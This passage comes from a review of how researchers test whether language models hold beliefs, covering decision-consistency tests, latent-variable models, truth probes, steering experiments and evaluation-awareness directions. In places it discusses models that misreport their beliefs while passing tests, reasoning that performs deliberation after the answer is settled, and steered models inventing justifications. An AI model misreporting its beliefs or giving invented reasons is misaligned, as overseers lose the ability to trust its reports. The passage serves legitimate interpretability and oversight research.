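The *sufficiency* test checks whether the stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the decisions reveal. Suppose a model states a 30 per cent chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. If it had no information beyond the stated probability, it would choose those 40 at random with respect to the disease, and about 12 of them would be ill. If 20 are ill, the decisions drew on information that the stated probability left out. A model can pass the test with inaccurate beliefs, such as wrongly stating 60 per cent for all these patients, as long as its decisions don't separate the sick from the healthy any better than its stated probabilities do.

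An agent that states random numbers and acts at random would also pass, so a *monotonicity* test checks that the stated probabilities and the decisions move together. For a condition that a patient either has or lacks, let $d_a$ be how much more the agent values action $a$ when the patient has the condition than when the patient does not. For any two stated probabilities $p < p'$, the test requires

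$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

In words, as the stated probability rises, the model must shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues do not know the values $d_a$, so they sort the stated probabilities into five groups and search for values that make the sum rise from each group to the next. They choose the values that make the smallest rise as large as possible, and report that rise. The decisions are strictly monotone if it is positive, and no set of values is consistent with them if it is negative.

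Their Proposition 5 proves that the two tests together are complete for this kind of data. A model passes both exactly when some nearly rational agent that sincerely holds the stated probabilities would produce the same pattern of statements, decisions and outcomes. (The agent in the proof may have a slightly broader kind of penalty than the original definition allows.) A researcher who sees only the model's replies and the outcomes, and assumes nothing about the model's goals, therefore cannot devise a stricter test.

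The proof does not establish that the model holds the stated belief. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. Suppose a model privately puts the risk at 40 per cent for one patient and 80 per cent for another, but always halves the figure before stating it. The halved figures contain the same information and put the patients in the same order, so the model passes both tests. An observer would conclude that it sincerely believes the risks to be 20 and 40 per cent and is unusually keen to diagnose. The model's behaviour fits both descriptions equally well, so the observer cannot tell which is true without an independent way to determine what the model wants.

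### What the medical tests found

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 on four diagnostic tasks. They ran GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning and counted these as two models. The tasks on structural heart disease and diabetes used real patient data. For the other two, on fever and crying, a pediatrics expert constructed the probabilities. Each task had 200 cases, each repeated five times, and the models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

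All 16 model-task pairs failed the sufficiency test. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers trained a statistical predictor to guess whether each patient had the condition, first from the model's stated probability alone and then from both that probability and the model's decision. The table gives the average reduction in squared prediction error from adding the decision, and the average result of the monotonicity test.

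| Model | Reduction in error from knowing the decision | Average monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | .063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | .112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | .052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | .074 |

Knowing the decision helped much more on some tasks than on others. On heart disease, it helped in all four pairings and cut the error by 16 per cent on average. Over all the tasks, the improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 pairings. Llama's decisions about diabetes reduced the error by about 30 per cent, while the other models' decisions on the same task barely reduced it. So the stated probabilities always left out some information, but often too little to help someone predict the diagnosis.

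The decisions were strictly monotone in 9 of the 16 pairings. Six more were compatible with a weaker pattern in which the decisions sometimes fail to shift but never clearly shift the wrong way. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly violated the requirement. The margins were smallest for diabetes, where no model was strictly monotone. A model can have a small margin without being incoherent. If it gives nearly every patient the same diagnosis, its decisions hardly change, so its margin will be close to zero.

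In a further check, Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability again and told the models that the answer would be scored by its squared error, a rule that rewards honest estimates. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's changed considerably more, so its stated probability depended partly on how the researchers asked for it.

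### Bets and the rules of probability

Degrees of belief should also guide bets. Arka Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in the direction that their stated probabilities favour, and Smolin and Wilder cite the study, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, as evidence that models' stated beliefs and actions are inconsistent. How serious an inconsistency is depends on the bet. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent but declines a bet that pays two points if it rains and costs one if it doesn't. The bet would gain 0.8 points on average, but a cautious person might also decline it. Accepting an even bet *against* rain is harder to explain, because a model with a 60 per cent belief in rain and an ordinary desire to win points would decline that bet. Tests of the direction of bets therefore have to assume that the model wants to win, an assumption that Yamin and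 colleagues avoid.

Probabilities also have to fit with one another. Smolin and Wilder cite *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* (Chacha Chen and colleagues, 2026) among the studies in which models' stated probabilities broke the mathematical rules. Yamin and colleagues tested one such rule, the law of iterated expectation, which requires an overall probability to equal the weighted average of the subgroup probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 50 per cent probability that a patient exercises, and puts the risk of diabetes at 10 per cent if the patient does and 40 per cent if not. It should then put the overall risk at 25 per cent. In most cases the models were much further from the required figure than a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the best, and models that did well on the tests of decisions did not always do well on this one.

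The last result suggests that "consistent beliefs" covers at least two separate abilities, and interpretationists have to say which one belief requires. Yamin and colleagues think an agent can sincerely hold beliefs that are not fully coherent as probabilities. People certainly do, and the speaker in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), an imagined dialogue, adds that people's reported beliefs do not necessarily explain their decisions. But we can't work out from the comparison with people how much incoherence is too much. For that, we need to measure how well a supposed belief predicts behaviour when every reply is somewhat unreliable.

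### One number behind sixteen replies

Smolin and Wilder measure belief by treating it as a *latent variable*, a quantity that is not directly observed but explains several observed replies at once. For each case, they assume a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that some event is true. Each reply depends on $z$, with some random variation. Once $z$ is fixed, the replies are independent, so any dependence between them must come from $z$.

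For a decision between two options, the link is

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $a_j = 1$ means that the model takes the action in prompt $j$, and $\text{logit}(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$ is the log-odds of $z$. The number $\beta_j$ determines how sharply the decision responds to the belief, and together with $\alpha_j$ it fixes the threshold at which the model is equally likely to act or not. If, for example, $\alpha_j = 2.77$ and $\beta_j = 2$, the threshold is a belief of .2. The model then acts about 17 per cent of the time when $z$ is .1 and about 75 per cent of the time when $z$ is .3. Requiring $\beta_j$ to be positive rules out a model that becomes less willing to screen a patient as it becomes more confident that the patient is ill.

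When the prompt asks for a probability, the reply comes from a distribution with $z$ as its average:

$$a_j \mid z \sim \text{Beta}\big(z\phi,\,(1-z)\phi\big)$$

A larger $\phi$ means less scatter around $z$. This equation puts $z$ on the scale of a probability. Without it, $z$ could be any quantity that orders the cases correctly.

The experiment covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and three subjects. In one, the models judged from survey data whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify hidden enemies, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, they forecast which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would have the higher average result. Each subject had 500 cases, with 16 prompts per case.

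Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one on a five-point scale and one as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions, and 12 of these came in matched sets. For example, one prompt told the model to recommend screening if the probability of kidney disease was at least 20 per cent. A second described a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary test, and a third offered a bet that would win four points if the patient was ill and lose one point if not. Someone who wanted only the best average result would make the same decision in all three.

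Smolin and Wilder estimated the equations from one set of cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they calculated $z$ from the three likelihood replies alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then calculated $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood replies. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Chance is .5. The most capable models scored roughly .8 to .95, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their replies. Weaker models scored much lower.

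For the best models, $z$ calculated from the stated numerical probability alone had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive power of $z$ calculated from all the other replies. Weaker models' decisions were harder to predict to begin with, and the stated probability was a much poorer guide to them.

The latent variable also suggests another explanation for the failed sufficiency tests. If a stated probability is a slightly unreliable measurement of the model's belief, a decision made in another conversation is a second measurement, and it will add some information about the outcome even if both come from the same belief. Smolin and Wilder repeated the sufficiency test with the inferred $z$ in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5 per cent on their scale, which differs from the one Yamin and colleagues used. However, Smolin and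 Wilder calculated $z$ from all 16 replies, including the decision they were testing, which makes the test easier to pass.

### Predicting decisions in new framings

A critic could still suspect that the equations succeed because each prompt has its own $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, which can absorb odd behaviour. Smolin and Wilder addressed this by using the same two parameters for all the matched decisions and adding the threshold $\tau_j$ that each prompt implies:

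$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau_j)\big]$$

They estimated this equation from two of the three framings, such as thresholds and costs, and used it to predict decisions in the third, such as bets. They also predicted decisions in a subject they had left out, and in a new subject and framing at once. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate, explaining about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy fell well below that of the original equations.

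This test is the best answer so far to the complaint that an interpreter can make sense of any behavior, because the interpreter commits to a rule before seeing the new kind of decision. The rule could fail, and it often did for the weaker models.

The weaker models' failures also followed a pattern. Smolin and Wilder compared the threshold at which a model switched with the threshold in its instructions, and plotted the results for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to following the instructions. The weaker models switched at different points depending on the framing, and often needed a higher degree of belief to recommend a bet than to take the same action under another description. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief, but not necessarily as probabilities to which they apply the stated rule. If a model states 60 per cent and declines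 a good bet, a single underlying number may therefore still predict both replies, even though they look inconsistent.

### Belief or summary of the case

All 16 prompts for a patient contain the same profile, with details such as age and blood-pressure history. The model could have a separate habit for each prompt, such as writing a higher number for older patients in one format and choosing "screen" more often for them in another. The replies would be correlated because every habit depends on the same profile. The latent variable might then summarize how ill each description sounds, even if the replies share no single belief.

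Smolin and Wilder repeated the analysis with two latent numbers for each case instead of one. If the replies had depended mainly on age for some prompts and mainly on blood pressure for others, two numbers should have predicted them better, but the improvement was negligible. More flexible curves relating $z$ to the replies also made almost no difference. The details of a case therefore seem to affect the replies in much the same way across prompts, which could result from either a shared belief or sixteen similar habits.

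Transfer between framings is stronger evidence. A general impression of how ill each patient sounds is enough to rank patients, but not to decide which of them exceed the threshold when a prompt sets it at 5 per cent rather than 33. To predict those decisions in a framing that wasn't used to estimate it, $z$ has to work as a probability. It does for the most capable models, but for the weaker ones a general impression remains a plausible explanation.

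The most direct check kept the case description the same and varied the model's reasoning. Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases in each subject, had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, and sampled five probability estimates from each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates for a given case, so the estimates did not depend only on the description.

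They then collected 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and followed each one with all 16 prompts. Replies generally predicted other replies after the same piece of reasoning better than they predicted replies after a different piece about the same case, sometimes substantially better. They still predicted replies after a different piece to some extent. So $z$ partly reflects the case, as any sensible belief should, and partly a conclusion the model reached on one occasion but not on another.

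This doesn't fully remove the worry, since the reasoning remains in the text the model reads before each reply. If that reasoning includes the sentence "this patient is probably healthy", every later reply may simply be based on it. The summary would then cover both the description and the reasoning. An interpretationist can answer that a written conclusion which guides many later decisions functions as a belief, much as a notebook entry might for a forgetful person. Anyone who thinks a belief must be an internal state will want to know what the sentence changed inside the model.

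Smolin and Wilder do not report how well an ordinary statistical predictor could forecast the models' decisions from the patient profile itself, which would be a useful comparison. If such a predictor did as well as $z$, attributing a belief would still give a shorter explanation, but it would not improve the predictions for familiar kinds of decision. Its advantage would be in predicting unfamiliar kinds, for which a predictor trained on past decisions has no examples to learn from.

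The experiment also varied the task much more than the answer format. Except when asking for a numerical probability, the prompts all told the model to reason first and then copy out one of several lettered options. In the decision prompts, option A was always the one that suited the event being true. A bias towards A could not by itself explain the results, because it would raise the chance of acting in every case alike and $\alpha_j$ would absorb it. But no prompt asked for a free-text answer, and the decisions were hypothetical recommendations rather than actions such as booking a flight. Good predictions from one lettered choice to another are therefore stronger evidence for a belief that is independent of how the researcher describes the decision than for one that is independent of the answer format.

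### Whose belief it is

If reasoning can change the predicted belief, it is unclear what has the belief. It could be the model as its developer released it, or the model together with the text of one conversation. Smolin and Wilder expect the answer to be somewhere in between, since all conversations with a model draw on the same training but can develop differently. Chalmers ties quasi-beliefs to the thread of a single conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) instead attributes mental states to the characters that emerge as a person and a model talk. It draws on Dennett's idea that a mind is a real pattern that allows efficient prediction.

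When a model plays a role, such as the badly informed tourist who flies to Sydney, it matters whether beliefs belong to the model or to the character. The belief that Sydney is the capital would predict everything the model says and does in that role. If beliefs belong to characters, the tourist has a false belief and no further explanation is needed. To attribute a belief to the model instead, the interpreter needs a wider range of behaviour, including what the model says after the instruction ends. The best explanation of all this behaviour is that the model takes Canberra to be the capital and is following an instruction to pretend otherwise.

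Widening the range in this way assumes that the researcher can tell when the pretence has stopped. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the same predictive account of belief but finds it harder to apply to models than to people or animals. A change of context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. A model asked the Sydney question with no instructions may therefore be playing another character, the helpful assistant, and the "no" that seems to express its own belief may be part of that role.

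## The view that a belief is an internal state that answers may misreport

Representationalists look for a language model's beliefs among the internal states that represent something and help to cause its behaviour. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended versions of this view long before language models existed.

If representationalists are right, an answer is only one effect of a belief, and other causes can also influence the answer. A steady "no" to the Sydney question may therefore come from a belief or from a habit of wording. A model playing the badly informed tourist may answer "yes" while still representing Canberra as the capital.

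A common objection to attributing stable beliefs to a model is that small changes to a prompt can change its answers. Goldstein and Levinstein reply in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the beliefs may be stable while the answers vary, for instance because the model aims to please whoever is asking. But anyone could defend attributing any belief to a model in this way, whatever it said, so the reply needs evidence other than the answers.

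Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give practical reasons to look inside the model for evidence of belief. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive money and may not be motivated by it. Researchers who have a model's files, however, can read every number it computes, change some of them and rerun it from the same starting state, which nobody can do with a person. Models' behaviour has become more informative since 2024, because they now plan and carry out long programming tasks, but internal access is still an advantage.

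### Evidence that models represent the world

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the main theories and argue that language models meet all of them. The state must carry information about what it represents, help cause the system's behaviour, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Its structure must mirror the structure of what it represents, and it must result from a process of selection.

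Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data did not describe the board or the rules. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When they edited the activations to change the state of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. The model also played equally well after openings left out of its training, so it had not simply memorized games.

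Other studies concern structure and reasoning. Given the numerical codes for shades of red, GPT-3 could match codes to shades of blue, which suggests that it had learned how colours relate to each other. Researchers found that the same internal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that separate parts of the network handle the translation into each language. This finding is especially relevant to answer formats because translating an answer, like changing its format, changes its words but keeps its meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training meets the selection condition because it keeps whatever improves the model's predictions, much as evolution keeps useful traits.

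There is strong evidence that models represent some features of the world, but representing something is not the same as believing it. A model could represent Sydney, Australia, and the idea of a capital city without having any state that marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models' representations guide behaviour stably enough to count as beliefs. They think the question will be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can keep learning what each internal state does.

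### How researchers train a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list often contains thousands of numbers. To train a probe for truth, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run each through the model, and save the activations for the statement's last word at one of the later layers. They choose the last word because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations for earlier words cannot reflect the whole statement.

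The probe never receives the statement itself. A simple probe takes the activations $x$ and calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant. The result $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and researchers read it as the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the average of

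$$-\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The penalty is large when the probe is confident and wrong.

Suppose a model has only two activations per token, and training the probe produces the weights 2 and −1 with $b = 0$. If the activations for "Canberra is the capital" are 1.5 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 2.5 and $p$ is .92. If those for "Sydney is the capital" are 0.2 and 1.4, the sum is −1 and $p$ is .27. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers often call a "truth direction", and the probe measures how far each statement's activations lie along it. A quicker way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true statements.

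Researchers then test the probe on statements it was not trained on. A good score means that something in the activations separates the true statements from the false ones in that collection. It might be truth or something else that correlates with truth there.

### Two early attempts to find truth

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes of this kind in 2023, using small neural networks instead of the single formula. They took activations from OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, for 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning about one subject. The probes did well on the subjects left out of their training.

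Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similar results. The probes judged about 82 per cent of statements about scientific facts correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of these statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on the negated statements was between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. They trained new probes after adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts reached only 53 to 60 per cent.

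The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth only in sentences without a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that adding negations to the training data would not remove the underlying problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, so they must leave out claims such as "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among settled statements, the true ones are nearly the same as those that are easy to verify online, those that are commonly believed and those that scientists accept. A probe that detected any of these other properties would score well, and the researchers could mistake it for a detector of truth.

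Using truth labels to train a probe for beliefs also causes a problem when the model is mistaken about a statement. A probe that correctly reads the model's belief then gets the label wrong, and training pushes it away from that reading. Researchers can limit this by using facts that the model almost certainly knows. But they often most need to know a model's belief when they can't assume that the belief is true.

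Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". It relies on the fact that exactly one statement in each pair is true, and nobody has to say which. If the probe gives the two statements in pair $i$ the values $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$, training reduces

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(1-p_i^+-p_i^-\big)^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2\Big]$$

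The squared term on the left penalizes the probe when the two values do not add up to 1. The term on the right stops it from giving every statement .5, which would make the left term zero without separating any statements. The right term is .25 when the values are .5 and .5, .16 when they are .6 and .4, and .0001 when they are .99 and .01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values even when the model is unsure, so the results cannot be the model's degrees of belief.

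Burns and colleagues reported that their method was often over 80 per cent accurate, slightly better than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model can represent a statement as true while answering that it is false, the kind of mismatch representationalists expect. The method did worse on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots, averaging 62.1 per cent.

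When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to simple sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30b, the probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At one layer, the probe's average output was .990 for sentences without a negation and .012 for sentences with one. It had mostly learned to detect the word "not", which produces a very low loss because each pair contains one sentence of each kind. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide this difference, and Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but the probes still detected it.

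A better adjustment might hide the negation, but it would not make truth the only solution. For any property $P$ that a statement $x$ might have, the rules of probability guarantee that

$$\Pr(x \text{ is true and has } P) + \Pr(x \text{ is false or lacks } P) = 1$$

If $P$ is "commonly believed", a probe for statements that are both true and commonly believed can be as consistent as a probe for truth. So although consistency rules out many possible signals, it cannot single out truth.

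The models, as well as the methods, may have caused some of the early failures. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, and that simple probes trained on labelled statements can find the truth direction when a model has a distinct one. Better models may therefore make it easier to find a consistent signal, but researchers still have to show that the signal works as a belief.

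### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein drew on these failures when they proposed their four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The better an internal state meets these conditions, the more useful it is to treat that state as a belief.

*Accuracy* requires the decoded values to be mostly right about matters on which the model can be expected to have true beliefs. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is that true beliefs would help explain its success. The signal that Levinstein and Herrmann found with the method of Burns and colleagues fails this condition because it is right only about half the time, although it reliably gives opposite values to a statement and its negation.

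*Coherence* requires the values for related statements to be consistent. If the model represents "Canberra is the capital" as true, it should represent "Canberra is not the capital" as false, and rewording a statement without changing its meaning should not change its value. The decoding method should also work on combinations, such as "Canberra is the capital and Sydney is on the coast". The rebuilt probes of Azaria and Mitchell's kind fail this requirement. Their accuracy on negated facts was below chance, which suggests that they often classified a sentence and its negation the same way.

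*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A signal that passed both tests for the sizes of numbers but could not distinguish true from false statements about the locations of cities would not meet this condition. If high values meant "true" for numbers and "false" for cities, Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as two decoding methods, even if both used the same activations. Such a signal would be of little help with a new subject, because nobody would know whether a high value meant "true" or "false."

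*Use* requires the state to help determine the model's output in the way a belief would. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate a failure with a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man can forecast prices well by reversing his uncle's predictions, but the reversed forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, since the uncle buys shares based on his original predictions. A probe can exploit a model's activations in the same way. In the Othello case, a powerful enough probe might have recovered the moves from the activations and computed the board from those moves. Editing the activations was important because it showed that the model also used the information about the board.

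Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for a game board or grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should start to prefer "is" to "are". But the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal, and a deceptive model benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for simple cases. If a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, and researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to recommend something else.

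Of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions, uniformity comes closest to independence from answer format, although they define it in terms of subjects. A signal could meet the other three within a single format. Suppose researchers always ask lettered questions and find a state that makes the model write "A" when the statement is true and "B" when it is false. The state could be accurate, coherent across statements and clearly in use, yet have nothing to do with the model's choice of a flight to Canberra. To rule this out, the researchers would have to apply the same decoding method when the model is about to write a word, a number or a booking. This would extend uniformity from subjects to formats and test whether one internal state lies behind all the answers.

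Failing that test would not prove that the model has no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic condition, because a state that appears in a different form each time is hard to find and use. They allow that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way. Such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of truth. Better methods might also reveal a common pattern where simple probes find several unrelated ones.

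Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that a model's activations contain information about its answer, that the model uses this information, and that the same state does this in every format. Recent experiments give good evidence for the first claim, some for the second, and only mixed evidence for the third.

### Information that is present before the answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a model's final answer while it was still writing out its reasoning. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, while GPQA-Diamond has much harder science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning.

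The researchers compared three ways to predict the model's final choice from an unfinished piece of reasoning. They used a probe, interrupted the model and made it answer at once, or showed the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer, if any, the writer seemed to have settled on. On R1, an ordinary probe that reads one token's activations averaged 32 per cent accuracy over the course of the reasoning, little better than chance. A probe that could combine activations from many tokens reached 88 per cent.

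On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed the choice. When asked about the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and then went through all the options three times, but the probe gave option B a probability above 90 per cent throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the model continues to write as though it were deciding.

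To measure the difference between easy and hard questions, they compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed. For R1, the average gap between the slopes for the probe and the text-reading model was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. These are differences in the rate of improvement, not in accuracy. On the easy questions, the probe started high and had little room to improve while the text-reading model caught up. On the hard ones, both improved at nearly the same rate. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

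To check that the probe was not computing the answers itself, Boppana and colleagues trained another probe on random answers, and it scored only 28 per cent. This is only limited reassurance, because even a very powerful probe should fail on new questions after training on random answers. The forced answers are better evidence because they come from the model, without a probe. On easy questions, then, R1 often has the information it needs to choose an answer well before it states one.

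It is less clear what that information is about. The probes predict a letter from A to D, and Boppana and colleagues say this format let them avoid decoding the answer's meaning. "B" may stand for a date in one question and a chemical in the next, so a probe that uses the same four categories for every question cannot be detecting those meanings directly. It must detect something that all choices of B have in common, such as the letter the model is about to give or the second place in the list. The probe for R1 also worked on the hard questions without further training, averaging 68 per cent accuracy. This shows that it detects the same kind of signal in both sets of questions, but the signal could still be a letter.

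The early letter seems to depend on the content of the options. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95 per cent confident and took the probe's letter as the answer, they kept 97 per cent of the model's accuracy on the easy questions and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. A preference for one position could not produce that accuracy, because the position of the right answer varies. The best explanation is that R1 judges the options early and links its judgement to a letter, which the probe reads. A probe for letters cannot show whether the same judgement would produce the corresponding answer in free text.

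### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can predict a model's answer from information that has no effect on that answer, so researchers have to change the activations to test whether the information affects the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* for decisions about whether to call a tool, an outside program such as a weather service. They tested two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests.

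Before either model had written any reasoning, a simple probe could predict whether it would call a tool. The probe scored above .90, where chance is .5, for all four combinations of model and request set, and above .95 for three of them. Some of this success may come from features of the prompts. For instance, some requests in one of the two sets come with no tools, which a probe could detect without reading any decision.

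The researchers then averaged the activations for requests where the model called a tool, subtracted the average for requests where it did not, and called the result $v$. They steered the model by replacing its activations $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushes it away. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering reversed the model's decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the requests. With the strongest steering and written reasoning switched on, the reversal rate ranged from 11 per cent, when they discouraged GLM from using tools on one set of requests, to 79 per cent, when they encouraged it on the other. No decision changed when, as a control, they added a vector of similar size from an unrelated set of true-or-false questions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction as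 well as its size.

This is much stronger evidence of use than Zhang and colleagues found, since their steering almost never changed Qwen3-4B-Instruct's preferred answer. But it doesn't show that the model's state before reasoning determined the outcome, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model reasoned. In many cases, as the low figures show, steering didn't change the decision, so other factors must contribute to it.

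A decision to use a tool is not a belief about the world either. When a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", Qwen3 had only a tool for changing the volume, and it correctly replied that it could not play music. After steering, it still wrote that the tool adjusted the volume and that the user wanted music, but it then wrote that the request might be about the tool and set the volume to 100. Steering changed its action but not its description of the tool, so it may have affected the model's inclination to act more than any belief about what the tool does.

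The case also shows why representationalists do not take a model's explanations at face value. Two other AI models compared the reasoning before and after steering. In one experiment, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which Qwen3 had switched to calling a tool, and in 53 of these they judged that it had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call. The written reasons could not have revealed the real cause of the switch, which was a vector the researchers had added.

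A successful intervention can show that a model uses a state in one setting without showing that it uses the same state elsewhere. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several kinds of truth probe across 16 models and three sets of statements. One kind found a direction that affected the models' behaviour but did not generalize well. Another, sAwMIL, was the only kind to find directions that were reliable, worked on other data and affected behaviour.

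### Whether the same state appears in every format

A more basic worry is that the direction a probe finds may depend on the researcher's choice of prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this for evaluation awareness, the supposed internal signal that a model is being tested. Researchers usually look for this signal by subtracting the average activations for prompts about ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce a test. The method does not specify which of the many possible prompts to use for either average.

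Noël wrote six descriptions of a test, such as an oversight team monitoring the conversation, and six of ordinary use, such as the model chatting privately with an ordinary person. Pairing each test description with each description of ordinary use gave 36 pairs, and so 36 directions for each of ten small open models from four families. Every pair surrounded exactly the same tasks, so any difference between a model's directions had to come from the descriptions.

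The directions were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Directions from the same pair of descriptions, but different halves of the tasks, had a similarity of .9995. Directions from different pairs averaged only .37, an angle of about 68 degrees, and that average is raised by pairs that share a description. About 27 per cent of the variance in the directions was common to all the descriptions, which implies a similarity of roughly .27 between pairs that share none. Repeating the experiment with more tasks would therefore give a very precise direction that still depended mostly on the wording.

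The scores researchers report from such directions were just as sensitive. Noël measured how well each direction separated 400 new test and ordinary prompts, and compared the results with model size in four Qwen2.5 models. Larger models tended to score higher for 21 of the 36 pairs of descriptions and lower for the other 15. Changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation between size and score from +.94 to −.82. The identity of the model accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. The share was still small in two other model families, at 3.2 and 13.1 per cent.

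Some of the apparent signal may be unrelated to evaluation. A simple word-counting program could separate the same 400 prompts almost perfectly, with a score of .993. When Noël rebuilt one published method but scrambled the labels that defined the direction, the result still reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores. Noël recommends using many prompts instead of one, and estimates that comparing models reliably would take about nine prompts under favourable assumptions.

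These results are a reason for caution in research on truth, which often uses the same subtraction method, but they do not show that truth directions are equally unstable. Noël's descriptions differ in meaning as well as wording, so a model might reasonably represent being watched by an oversight team differently from taking part in a benchmark. The Sydney question, by contrast, keeps its meaning when the answer changes from "no" to "B". Noël also limits the conclusion to the method of measurement and does not deny that models represent being tested.

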